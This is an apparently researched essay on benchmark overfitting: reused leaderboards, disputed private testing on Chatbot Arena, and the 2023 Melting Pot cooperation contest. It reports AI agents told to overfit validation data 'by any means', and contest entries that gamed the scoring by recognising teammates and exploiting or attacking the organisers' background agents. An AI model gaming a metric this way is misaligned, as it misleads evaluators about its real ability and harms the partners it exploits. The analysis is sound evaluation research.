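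Blum and Hardt suggest that people overfit much less than they could because most researchers react only to clear improvements over the previous best, and so behave much as if the Ladder were in place. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, that successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly. They had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, then gave a summary of at most 32 tokens (fragments of words) to fresh agents that had never received a validation score. The fresh agents largely matched the original results. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores.

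Bertran and colleagues then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Short summaries did not preserve these gains, presumably because describing the quirks of thousands of examples takes more than a few words.

Describing the quirks of a test with few scenarios takes far less information. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 different sequences. With k = 1,024, the first formula gives a possible error of 0.03 for a test with 5,000 items, but 0.67 for a test with 12.

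The Kaggle result also comes from leaderboards that report a single number. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the Ladder's kind of protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores, such as one for each task, because a submission can be the best in many ways. They attacked four language model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. When the leaderboard published task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had dominated, in 95% of trials the attacker's entry came first on the reused test but not on fresh data. When it published only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary developers run into the problem. A cooperation contest that reports a separate score for each game gives this richer kind of feedback.

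Some small tests have also been used heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if all 10,000 entries had been fixed before any scores were reported, the bound for 100 tasks would be 0.25.

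### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On the Chatbot Arena website, users compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site before releasing one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

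To see how much a company could gain from repeated submissions, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each add about 11 rating points, a gain that disappears as new users vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their paper describes them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from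 20 versions in another. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ.

LMArena has the better argument about selection by luck, because fresh votes do remove its effect. The identical copies show only that a 17-point difference was within the noise. But companies were also choosing among versions that really differed. LMArena considers this harmless, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. It is harmless if the version that Arena users prefer is also better elsewhere, but fresh votes from the same kind of user can't show whether it is.

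When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. This is some evidence that a higher leaderboard score may not reflect a broader improvement. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the Arena itself.

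### Does the reassurance extend to cooperation contests?

Repeated submissions may overfit a cooperation contest's leaderboard less than the worst case suggests. Training an agent for a complex game takes much longer than adjusting a classifier, so few teams can make thousands of submissions. The worst case also requires someone to deliberately use the scores to learn about the test, and Kaggle entrants rarely seem to have done so, even with prize money at stake. Entries in a cooperation contest often face the same scenarios, which makes the differences between their scores more reliable than the scores themselves.

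The small number of scenarios is the most obvious reason to doubt that Kaggle's results apply to cooperation contests. Kaggle competitions showed little overfitting on tests with thousands of items, but the results are unclear for tests with about a hundred, and there is no evidence for tests with 12 or 51. Simplicity is also less of a safeguard against overfitting in games, because even a rule that fits in one sentence, as Agent H's does, may work with only one group of players.

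An entry's score is more sensitive to small changes when its partners respond to what it does. One early defection can make a partner defect for the rest of a match, whereas a classifier's output doesn't change the photograph it is classifying. Choosing a rule based on earlier scores can therefore backfire, as it did for the two people who entered the revised DOWNING in Axelrod's second tournament.

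Scores can also change when the other players change. GRIM owed its high place in 2004 largely to the Southampton helpers, which most other entrants could not have foreseen. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the strength of opponents, but it assumes that if player A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C too. Mixed-motive games often break this assumption, since an exploiter can do well against one kind of partner and badly against another. A change of partners may also explain the lower final scores that participants in the 2024 Concordia contest reported.

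Kaggle's private and public tests come from the same source, so the private tests can detect entries fitted to chance features of the public sample but not entries fitted to the source. The same limit applies to a cooperation contest that reuses its partner programs in the hidden scenarios. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between data sources may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test, and Recht and colleagues' results support this. A large fall in scores in a cooperation contest is therefore more likely to come from new partners or games than from repeated submissions, at least if teams made only a few submissions. With a dozen scenarios and many submissions, either could be the cause.

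Organisers could often use existing records to tell whether a drop in score comes from repeated submissions or from new partners. Each team's first submission should lose little between development and the final evaluation if repeated submissions are to blame, but about as much as later ones if new partners are. Roelofs and colleagues made a similar comparison on the four largest accuracy contests and found the fewest suspicious gaps between public and private scores among first submissions.

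## Scores on hidden scenarios in the 2023 Melting Pot contest

The 2023 Melting Pot contest tested agents with hidden partners and allowed repeated submissions, so a fall in scores could have come from either. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and researchers at MIT ran the contest. More than 600 people in over 100 teams prepared agents for four simulated worlds, and the organisers ranked the agents on 51 scenarios that entrants could not inspect. Eight teams beat the best baseline in the final, as many as in each earlier phase. That steady count is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, partly because the hidden scenarios closely resembled the public ones.

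### Residents and visitors

Each player in a Melting Pot substrate (the game world and its rules) is either a focal agent, which comes from the entry under test, or a background agent, which the organisers supply. A scenario is in resident mode if most of its players are focal agents, and in visitor mode if most are background agents.

Entrants could train in the substrates as much as they liked, but they did not know how many of their agents would play in a given scenario. The number matters because one greedy agent in a large group may do little harm, while a group of them can ruin a shared resource. Resident scenarios test whether a group of focal agents keeps cooperating when a few strangers join, and visitor scenarios test whether a few focal agents can adapt to the habits of an established group.

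Each team submitted a separate group of agents for each game, and the agents could communicate only through their actions in the game. A group could consist of a single agent, in which case all the focal agents in a scenario were copies of it. In resident mode, most of an agent's partners therefore came from its own team. One public scenario, with seven focal agents and one background agent, was close to self-play. *Melting Pot 2.0* notes that most of the focal agents' return there depends on how well they cooperate with one another.

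### How the organisers built the background agents

The organisers trained their background agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many times and gradually favours whatever earns it reward. They could sometimes get the behaviour they wanted by adjusting the training. For one game, they produced an aggressor by training it alongside agents that received extra reward for firing at players. The aggressor itself received only the game's ordinary reward, so it learned to fight without neglecting the resources that earned points. To get agents that planted green berries, they trained a larger set and picked those that planted green most often.

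Conditional behaviour, such as cleaning a river only when others clean it, is harder to train with a single reward, so the organisers used a method they call the puppet. They first trained a neural network to pursue any of several goals, switching the goal at random and rewarding the network for following the current one. A short hand-written program then chose the goal during play. For a reciprocating cleaner, the program could be as simple as "if at least two other players are cleaning, clean; otherwise, eat apples". The program received direct information about events in the game, whereas the entrants' agents had to work from images of their surroundings.

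A background agent also has to behave as intended with players it has never encountered. Trivedi and colleagues trained some of these agents with stand-ins for the agents that entrants were likely to submit. They then watched each candidate in 10 to 30 test games with familiar and unfamiliar partners, and rejected those that did not behave as intended.

The organisers knew what each background agent was supposed to do, so they could say what a scenario tested. The drawback was the background agents' narrow range of behaviour. Some reacted to the focal agents, but they followed fixed rules and didn't learn from one game to the next.

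### The four games

| Game | Players | What cooperation requires | Public scenarios (resident / visitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Sharing the work of cleaning a river | 5 / 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Cooperating in pairs, without being exploited | 2 / 4 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Agreeing on one crop despite different tastes | 1 / 2 |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Leaving the neighbours' land alone | 2 / 2 |

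In Clean Up, players earn a point for every apple they eat. Apples grow more slowly as a river fills with pollution, and stop growing when it gets too dirty. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each player does better if someone else cleans it. In one public scenario, four focal agents played with three free riders that never cleaned. In others, the background agents took turns, cleaning for 200 steps and then eating for 200, or cleaned only when two or three other players were already cleaning.

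The Prisoner's Dilemma game lets players cooperate to different degrees. Players start with one green and one red token and collect more from the map. When two players meet, each one's share of green tokens is the weight it gives to cooperating, and their payoffs are calculated from the standard values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If one player has collected three more green tokens and the other three more red ones, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and they earn 0.84 and 3.84. Two players with weights of 0.8 would earn 2.76 each, and two with weights of 0.2 would earn 1.56 each. Several public scenarios used partners like GRIM, though some tolerated one or two defections before they stopped cooperating.

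Allelopathic Harvest has 348 berry plants, at first divided equally among red, green and blue. Half of the players prefer red berries and half prefer green. A berry of the preferred colour is worth 2 points and any other is worth 1. If b plants have the same colour, each unripe berry of that colour ripens with probability

0.000005 × b

at each step. With 116 plants of each colour, this is 0.00058. If the players replant everything in one colour, it rises to 0.00174, three times as fast. A player who eats every colour averages 4/3 points a berry in the mixed field. In an all-red field, a player who prefers green gets only 1 point a berry but has three times as many to eat, and so earns 2.25 times as much as before (assuming that players share the berries equally, and ignoring the time spent planting). Everyone therefore gains from agreeing on a colour, but they disagree about which one, and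 each would rather eat than plant.

In Territory: Rooms, each player starts in its own room and earns rewards from walls it has painted in its colour. Players can break through walls and take over a neighbour's room, but broken walls are permanently destroyed. Players can easily keep the peace by staying in their own rooms. An invader may gain a lot, but it leaves its own room undefended, and the fighting can spread.

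In some scenarios, agents could earn a high return without cooperating, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page stated that they would have to cooperate. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, a single focal agent visiting unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma game earns the most by always defecting. In Territory: Rooms, a single focal agent visiting eight inactive players can take most of the map. In one Clean Up scenario, two visitors can stop cleaning as soon as their five partners have started, because the partners then keep one another cleaning. The invented agent H would have done well in scenarios like these.

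Trivedi and colleagues used a weaker condition to choose the scenarios, requiring only that an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. A scenario with an exploitable partner can meet that condition without giving agents a reason to cooperate. Scenarios with reciprocators or aggressors could offset this if they made up enough of the test.

### The score

The organisers measured an entry's result in a scenario by the average reward of its m focal agents:

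F = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m.

Rewards in one game can be much larger than in another, so the organisers rescaled F using two reference values. If W is the return of the worst baseline in that scenario and B the return of the best, the score is

s = (F − W) / (B − W).

With W = 20 and B = 120, an entry scores 1.25 if its focal agents average 145 and −0.1 if they average 10. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, averaged these scores over the scenarios in each game and then across the four games, so each game counted equally however many scenarios it had. In the public set, one Allelopathic Harvest scenario counted for 1/12 of the total, and one Clean Up scenario for 1/36.

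An entry could score above 1 overall without beating the best baseline in every game. Scores had no upper limit, so an entry that scored 2.2 in one game and 0.7 in the other three would average 1.075. But B can come from a different baseline in each scenario, so a single baseline would average 1 only if it were the best in all of them.

The formula leaves out the background agents' rewards, even though the organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence includes social welfare. *Melting Pot 2.0* treats the background return as a secondary measure, and it doesn't use the total return of all players because that total is always zero in a purely competitive game. That reason makes sense for a suite of more than 50 substrates, but it didn't apply to this contest, because none of the four games was purely competitive.

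Trivedi and colleagues describe the reference values in two ways. In one place, W and B are the worst and best results among the baselines in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which is also how AIcrowd announced the rule. In another, they come from a random policy and from "exploiters", agents trained directly on a test scenario. Under the first description, a score above 1 means doing better than a learning agent that had never met the scenario's partners, while under the second it means doing better than an agent that had practised with them, which is much more impressive.

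*Melting Pot 2.0* partly reconciles the two descriptions. It includes random agents and exploiters in its comparison, then assigns 0 to the worst agent's result (W) and 1 to the best agent's (B). These agents were often the random agent and the exploiter, but there were exceptions in two of the contest's games. In Clean Up with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In Territory: Rooms with eight inactive players, the random agent did better than some of the trained ones. If all the baselines fail at a scenario, B is barely above W and a small gain produces a large score. With W = 10 and B = 12, for example, an entry that earns 16 scores 3.

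The organisers created the 51 hidden scenarios for the contest, so they presumably had to rerun the baselines on them. If they included exploiters, they also had to train new ones on those scenarios.

### Three phases

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden, with scores reported | 20 | 23 | 8 |
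| Final | 51 hidden, including those 12 | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, entrants had the code for the 22 scenarios and full details of the background agents. They could make two submissions a day and use the scenarios for any purpose, including training. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, one leading team added the public background agents to its training. This slowed training without helping much, and the team left those agents out of its final version.

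The practice phase lasted ten days. The organisers picked three hidden scenarios at random from each game and reported scores on them, but kept the code and the background agents secret. Teams could submit twice a day, so each could get about 20 scores and adjust its agents after each one. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* prohibited people from entering several teams to get around the submission limits.

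The final used 51 scenarios, including the 12 from the practice phase, so only 39 were new to teams that had taken part in that phase. AIcrowd had announced the practice set as new validation scenarios from the same distribution as the final test, so entrants may not have realised that the final would include the same ones. The overlap could raise a final score slightly. If a team gained 0.2 on the 12 practice scenarios by tuning its agents to them, and nothing on the others, its average over all 51 would rise by about 0.05.

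For the final, each team could enter only its earlier submissions, up to three of them, and the best one determined its rank. Keeping the best of three inflates scores, and the rule didn't favour all teams equally. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses the final scores of 26 submissions from 12 teams. Seven of those teams had three submissions in the data and five had only one. It also reports that eight weaker submissions played 20 episodes per scenario instead of 80.

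### Why equal counts don't show that scores held up

Eight is only the number of teams that scored above 1, so a team could fall from 1.5 in practice to 1.1 in the final and still be counted. Scores varied enough to allow such falls. Tešić and colleagues' statistical model gives an average of 1.20 for the 26 submissions, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 between them (counting every scenario equally). The eight teams may also have differed between practice and the final, since one could drop below 1 while another rose above it.

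The practice phase also had fifty fewer teams than the development phase, and those that stayed had probably put more work into their agents. So the rise in the share of teams scoring above 1, from 11% to 35%, could have happened without any agent improving. In the final, each team's score also came from the best of up to three submissions.

The organisers' rescaling can also hide a fall in returns. Suppose the final scenarios were harder and halved every agent's return, including the baselines'. F, W and B would all halve, and s would stay the same. This is useful for comparing entries on tests of different difficulty, but it means a steady score doesn't show that the agents earned as much as before.

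A better comparison would track each selected submission across the phases, with separate averages for the 22 public, 12 practice and 39 new scenarios. If teams had fitted their submissions to the practice scenarios, scores should be lower on the new scenarios than on the practice ones, and the drop should be largest for submissions that teams revised most often in response to practice scores. The published results give team scores only for the final.

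Those final scores seem repeatable. Trivedi and colleagues found little overlap between the 95% confidence intervals of the top 12 teams. The order also held when they discarded the best and worst quarter of the runs, although the scores moved closer together. But if the intervals come from the 80 episodes, they show only that the teams would probably finish in a similar order on the same 51 scenarios.

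### How hidden the test was

Entrants could not see the final scenarios' code or background agents, but they knew much about what to expect. The organisers deliberately kept the hidden scenarios similar to the public ones and built them from the same classes. They varied the number of focal and background agents, switched between resident and visitor mode, and changed the types of partner. A new scenario might have reciprocators where a public one had agents that followed a convention, or mix the two.

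Trivedi and colleagues say that the contest's background agents, which served as partners in the hidden scenarios, were either identical to those in the earlier Melting Pot papers or made by the same process. As in the 2018 Hanabi contest, entrants could prepare for the hidden test by studying what the organisers had already released.

*Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, distinguishes between tests drawn from the same distribution as the training data and tests that exclude anything too similar to a training example. The Melting Pot final was much closer to the first kind. It could more easily detect an agent that had memorised particular line-ups than one that had learned to exploit a type of partner.

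There is also some evidence that the 51 scenarios tested fewer separate abilities than their labels suggest. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, using 16 labels. Tešić and colleagues found that "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios, that "teaching" and "sanctioning" also matched each other exactly, and that some labels applied to only a few scenarios.

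The organisers later judged that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had expected, and recommended more variety in future contests. They suggested that the similarity may have helped teams reach the top by excelling in only a few of the games. It also makes the eight teams' success harder to interpret, because an entry fitted to the kinds of scenario in the public set should have kept its score in the final, just as an entry that cooperated well in general should have.

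The final tested whether agents could cope with new mixtures of partners and different numbers of their own copies. A program that depended on one exact line-up would have failed. But unlike in Axelrod's tournaments, entries never played with other teams' agents, so their only unfamiliar partners were agents the organisers had made. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), whose team came second, describe in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* how they added simple background agents of their own to the training for some games, to keep their agents from specialising in one type of opponent. The final could not show whether this also prepared the agents for partners that another team had trained to win.

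The contest could not test agents on new games, because teams submitted finished agents for four games they already knew. Each team could prepare an unrelated set of agents for each game, as the winning team did by writing separate rules for each. Trivedi and colleagues formally define what they were evaluating as a training method that takes any game and produces agents for it. The organisers could have tested such a method by running it on a fifth game that entrants had never seen.

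## How the leading Melting Pot entries won

Marlshmallows, the team that won the 2023 Melting Pot contest, wrote separate rules by hand for each of the four games instead of having its agents learn to play. In at least one game, its agents identified their teammates and attacked everyone else. Several rival teams used similar methods or wanted to. The contest ranked entries only by what their own agents earned, so teams lost no points for this.

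### The winning rules

AIcrowd asked for creative solutions based on multi-agent reinforcement learning, but a team could submit fixed rules instead. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the ones that won.

In Clean Up, where apples stop growing unless someone cleans the river, the agents first walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to eat apples for the rest of the game. Any agent that had not reached the wall by then became an extra cleaner. A cleaner left to eat apples if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it had recently seen enough other players in the water. The threshold was two players for one cleaner and three for the other, so they were unlikely to leave together. A cleaner that had left went back to the river after seeing no apples for three steps.

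This is a sensible division of labour, but how much it helps others depends on who the other agents are. If the background agents never clean, the two cleaners keep working and everyone benefits. But if four background agents are already in the river, both cleaners see more than enough helpers and leave, and all the entry's agents eat apples that grow because the background agents are cleaning.

In Territory: Rooms, a player knocked out by a zapping beam never returns. The winning agents opened with a fixed routine of turning and firing the harmless claiming beam, which paints walls. If a neighbour did not do the same, they treated it as an outsider. An agent can see only about four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a greeting for later meetings. When two agents first saw each other, each had to fire the claiming beam. An outsider might fire it for other reasons,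 but a teammate had at most eight players to greet, so any player seen firing more than eight times had to be an outsider.

The agents then claimed walls that were free or belonged to outsiders. From step 70, they broke through walls to reach more. They tried to zap any outsider they could reach, without first checking whether it had been aggressive. They searched for the shortest safe path and attacked during the delay before the outsider could fire again.

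In Allelopathic Harvest, the team chose red as the berry colour in advance. Its agents ate the nearest ripe berry and, if there was none, replanted the nearest berries of other colours as red. They also zapped any green player who came within range.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the agents collected red tokens, which stand for defection, and took green ones only when they could see no red. After collecting two of either colour they approached the nearest available player. They made no attempt to recognise teammates. An agent that adds two red tokens to its starting pair has three red and one green, so its weight on cooperation is 0.25. Two such agents earn

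3(0.25)² + 5(0.75)(0.25) + 1(0.75)² = 1.69

each, while two agents that had collected green tokens instead would earn 2.69 each. The rule does well against cooperative strangers and badly among its own copies. Trivedi and colleagues compared eight entries in detail and found that the winner was the weakest of them in this game.

### Recognising teammates

The second-placed team trained neural networks but added its own rules, which it called prior strategies. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began by colouring only the middle of the wall on each of their four sides. Qin and colleagues explain that agents could recognise teammates by this behaviour and then try to take the other players' land. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent was supposed to turn itself blue once all the berries were the same colour. Blue was unpopular, so any other blue player was probably a teammate.

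A team called monkey_king wrote rules for every game. In Clean Up, its agents lined up at a meeting point by the river, and at step 30 they divided the work according to how many teammates had arrived. With two, one ate and the other cleaned when necessary. With three, one always cleaned and two ate. Larger groups had one permanent cleaner and one part-time cleaner, and the rest ate. The winning team's method was very similar, but its agents would have gathered in a different place.

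MeltingTeam, which relied on reinforcement learning, thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma game was to cooperate with teammates (the focal agents) and defect on background agents. But the team found the two too hard to distinguish using images, so it settled for training agents that cooperated with everyone. To do this, it changed the payoffs in training to 3 for mutual cooperation and zero for anything else.

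Not every leading entry depended on recognition. The team Tess-v1 heavily rewarded its Prisoner's Dilemma agents for cooperative encounters, whoever the partner was. But it rewarded its Territory agents more for killing a player than for capturing a wall.

Resident mode, in which most players come from the same entry, makes recognition valuable. Suppose seven agents from one entry and one outsider play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with each pair meeting equally often. Each of the seven then plays a teammate in six of every seven meetings. The table shows the seven agents' average earnings per meeting.

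| Rule used by the seven | Outsider always cooperates | Outsider always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| Defect on everyone | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Cooperate with teammates, defect on the outsider | 3.29 | 2.71 |

Recognising copies of itself adds only about 0.14 to 0.29 points to what a plain cooperator earns, but about 1.7 points to what a defector earns, because the defectors stop hurting one another. In visitor mode, a lone defector among seven unconditional cooperators earns 5 points a meeting, but it does terribly when surrounded by its own copies. If it can recognise them, it can exploit strangers when visiting and still cooperate at home. This flexibility was useful because entrants did not know how many of their own agents would be in a scenario.

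The Southampton programs of 2004 also used opening moves as signals, but most of them sacrificed their own scores to help one winner. Melting Pot averaged the rewards of all the focal agents, so a sacrifice raised the score only if a teammate gained more than the agent lost. Teammates in the leading Melting Pot entries cooperated with one another but treated outsiders differently.

### What happened to the background agents

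Trivedi and colleagues compared the background agents' average return with the focal agents' return for the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often had low background returns, and the problem was worst with hand-written rules. The organisers concluded that many focal agents cooperated with each other but not with the background agents.

Videos showed two examples of this. In Territory: Rooms, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. In Clean Up, some background agents would start cleaning if a focal agent did. The focal agents formed lines to identify one another, got the background agents to start cleaning, and then switched to eating apples full-time. Trivedi and colleagues note that this second strategy need not be antisocial, because the river stays clean and the background agents can eat too when they are not working. However, the background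 agents are left to do the cleaning.

A low background return isn't enough to show that an entry cooperates badly. If a background agent always defects, tit for tat cuts that agent's earnings from 5 points a round to 1, and few people would call this a failure to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, a page announcing the competition, gave sanctioning defectors as an example of the cooperative behaviour the foundation hoped to see. Territory is also partly a contest for a limited supply of walls, so one player's gain is often another's loss. The background returns would be more informative if they were separated by type of partner, because a low return for an aggressor could reflect good defence, while a low return for an unconditional cooperator almost certainly means that another player exploited it.

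The winner's rules fill much of this gap. Its Territory agents attacked any outsider they could reach, whether it was inactive or aggressive. Its Prisoner's Dilemma agents preferred red tokens before they had met anybody, so neither rule was a response to a partner's bad behaviour.

The organisers also found that the top two teams had done very well in a few games and badly in others. They thought this was probably because the teams had overfitted their agents' training to certain games. That explanation does not fit the second-placed team, Qin and colleagues. Their worst result was in Allelopathic Harvest, where they had swapped the codes for red and blue berries, an error they discovered on the last day of the competition. They did well in Clean Up and Territory and about as well as the other top teams in the Prisoner's Dilemma game.

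It also doesn't fit the winner very well. Each game had its own agents, so being good at Territory could not make an entry worse at the Prisoner's Dilemma, except by using up the team's time. Uneven scores show that a team's methods worked better in some games than in others. Overfitting would instead show up as a drop in score when the partners changed within a game.

### The organisers' lessons

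Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. The first was that hand-written rules overfitted to the focal agents' return more than learned behaviour did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, but had not anticipated that people would write rules to exploit it.

The rival teams' methods suggest a narrower conclusion. MeltingTeam would have exploited the difference if its agents had been able to see it, and the second-placed team combined learning with hand-written signals because it had no other way to tell players apart. Learning from images was a practical obstacle in 2023, and it would be rash to expect it to stop a more capable learner with the same reward from exploiting the difference.

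The second lesson was that ranking teams game by game would have stopped a team from winning through a few very high scores. Suppose one entry scores 2.9 in one game and 0.7 in the other three, while ten others score about 1.1 in every game. The first entry averages 1.25 and wins under the contest's rule. It comes last by average rank, since it is first once and eleventh three times. Ranking by game would reward doing well across games, but it would not protect the background agents, because an entry could come first in all four games by exploiting them.

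The third lesson addresses that problem by recommending several measures of social welfare. The example of seven teammates and one outsider shows why a single total isn't enough. If all eight players cooperate, each earns an average of 3 and the total is 24. If the seven exploit the outsider, they earn 3.29 each, the outsider earns nothing, and the total is 23. This 4% drop would be easy to miss or to outweigh with better play elsewhere. A measure based on the worst-off player, which Trivedi and colleagues mention as an alternative, falls from 3 to 0. In visitor mode the outsiders are the majority, so the total gives their losses much more weight.

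Alongside these criticisms, the organisers claimed that the contest had advanced learning methods. Several of the teams that beat the best baseline had used deep reinforcement learning, which Trivedi and colleagues call significant progress on cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The best support for the claim comes from the second-placed team's work on Clean Up, where its agents used almost no hand-written strategy. The team trained them on their combined reward, penalised them for lingering where there was nothing to do, and added a selfish background player. Qin and colleagues report that their entry led the Clean Up ranking at one point, and Clean Up remained one of its two strongest games.

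So learning could match or beat hand-written rules in at least one difficult game. It is less clear whether learning produced better cooperation with strangers, because training agents on their combined reward teaches them to help one another. The same networks needed hand-written signals in Territory, where the aim was to take land from everyone else. The organisers' claim is convincing when applied to focal returns.

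### Measuring abilities from scores

A total score can't show why an entry did well. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for finding out, called a measurement layout. Suppose an agent fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be unable to get there. If it succeeds at other tasks that require memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely.

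To apply the method, researchers label each task with the abilities it requires and write a formula for how abilities and requirements produce a score. They use Bayesian statistics to find the ability levels that best explain an agent's results. Burden and colleagues tried it on 68 entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. They multiplied an agent's chance of seeing the reward by its chance of reaching it, because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see where to go.

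Tešić and colleagues applied this method to the Melting Pot submissions in 2025. They removed the three duplicates from the organisers' 16 labels for cooperation demands, then kept only the labels associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: visiting, reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, and being prosocial towards newcomers.

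Each entry has an ability for each demand, between 0 and 1, and a single base chance that stands in for the ability wherever a demand is absent. The predicted score is the product of seven numbers:

predicted score = (abilities for the demands present) × (base chance)^(number of demands absent).

Scores here are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and differ from the contest scores, in which 1 meant matching the best baseline. Multiplying means strength in one kind of cooperation cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

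Take a scenario labelled with visiting and reciprocity and nothing else. The winning submission had an estimated ability of 0.974 for visiting and 0.416 for reciprocity, and a base chance of 0.837. Five of the seven demands are absent, so its predicted score is

0.974 × 0.416 × 0.837⁵ = 0.166.

The next table repeats the calculation for other combinations and for a lower-scoring submission from the team labeled Team 4 in the analysis. That submission's values were 0.508 for visiting, 0.820 for reciprocity and 0.811 for the base chance.

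| Demands present | Winning submission | Team 4's submission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.288 | 0.231 |
| Visiting | 0.335 | 0.145 |
| Reciprocity | 0.143 | 0.233 |
| Visiting and reciprocity | 0.166 | 0.146 |

The winner's predicted score halves when a scenario requires reciprocity, while Team 4's hardly changes. More generally, higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries had higher ability in reciprocity and convention following. One Team 6 submission, for example, had a convention-following ability of 0.733, compared with the winner's 0.570.

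The statistical model's low figure for reciprocity agrees with what the winning team wrote. Agents that collect red tokens whatever their partners do are not reciprocating, and several scenarios in that game had partners that punished defection for the rest of the match.

### Does a high base chance mean exploitation?

Tešić and colleagues suggested that leading entries had exploited a weakness in the contest by gaining much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. They thought the problem might extend beyond hand-written rules, because some of the learned entries had base chances about as high as the winner's. All five researchers had also worked on the contest report, so they were criticizing their own project.

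One possible explanation for the pattern, which they acknowledge, is competence. An agent that finds the shortest path to an apple and avoids bumping into walls will earn more with almost any co-players. The winning team's agents used exact path-finding, while Qin and colleagues admit that their own agents handled direction poorly. A difference like that would raise the base chance without the agents exploiting anyone.

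An entry that scores well on average will almost inevitably get a high base chance under this formula. Most labels apply to few scenarios, so in a typical scenario most of the seven numbers multiplied together are copies of the base chance. When no demands are present, all seven are. A base chance of 0.837 then predicts a score of 0.288, and one of 0.743, the figure for a low-ranked submission, predicts 0.125. The finding that high scorers have high base chances therefore partly restates the fact that they scored well.

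Another problem is that a scenario can count as having no demands even if it requires cooperation. Tešić and colleagues dropped six labels, including "resident", "defense" and "flexibility", because they were not associated with lower scores. A scenario in which seven teammates have to share the cleaning could therefore have none of the seven remaining demands. An entry that divided the work well would get a higher base chance, even though it had cooperated. In-group recognition and attacking outsiders would also raise the base chance.

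The model also leaves out which game a scenario belongs to. Trivedi and colleagues had included this in an earlier set of profiles, along with four of the labels. On scenarios left out of the fitting, those profiles had an average squared error of about 0.026 across eight entries, compared with 0.055 for predicting each entry's mean score. A separate prediction program relied most on whether the focal agents were visitors and whether the game was Clean Up or Territory. If an entry is very good at a game whose scenarios carry few of the seven labels, that skill will appear in the model as a high base chance. Tešić and colleagues list the omission of games as a limitation and say they had too little data to include them.

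Small samples make the individual abilities uncertain as well. The winner's ability in teaching could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93, a range that covers most of the other entries. The range for the base chance, 0.831 to 0.842, is misleadingly narrow. Tešić and colleagues divided each scenario's 80 episodes into 16 blocks of five and treated the blocks as separate observations, although all 16 came from one scenario. They also held back a fifth of the blocks to test the model's predictions. If they chose these at random, nearly every scenario in the test had also been used to fit the model, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model predicts scores in new scenarios. Even so, the model predicted some entries' scores poorly, and the researchers left those entries out of their discussion of abilities.

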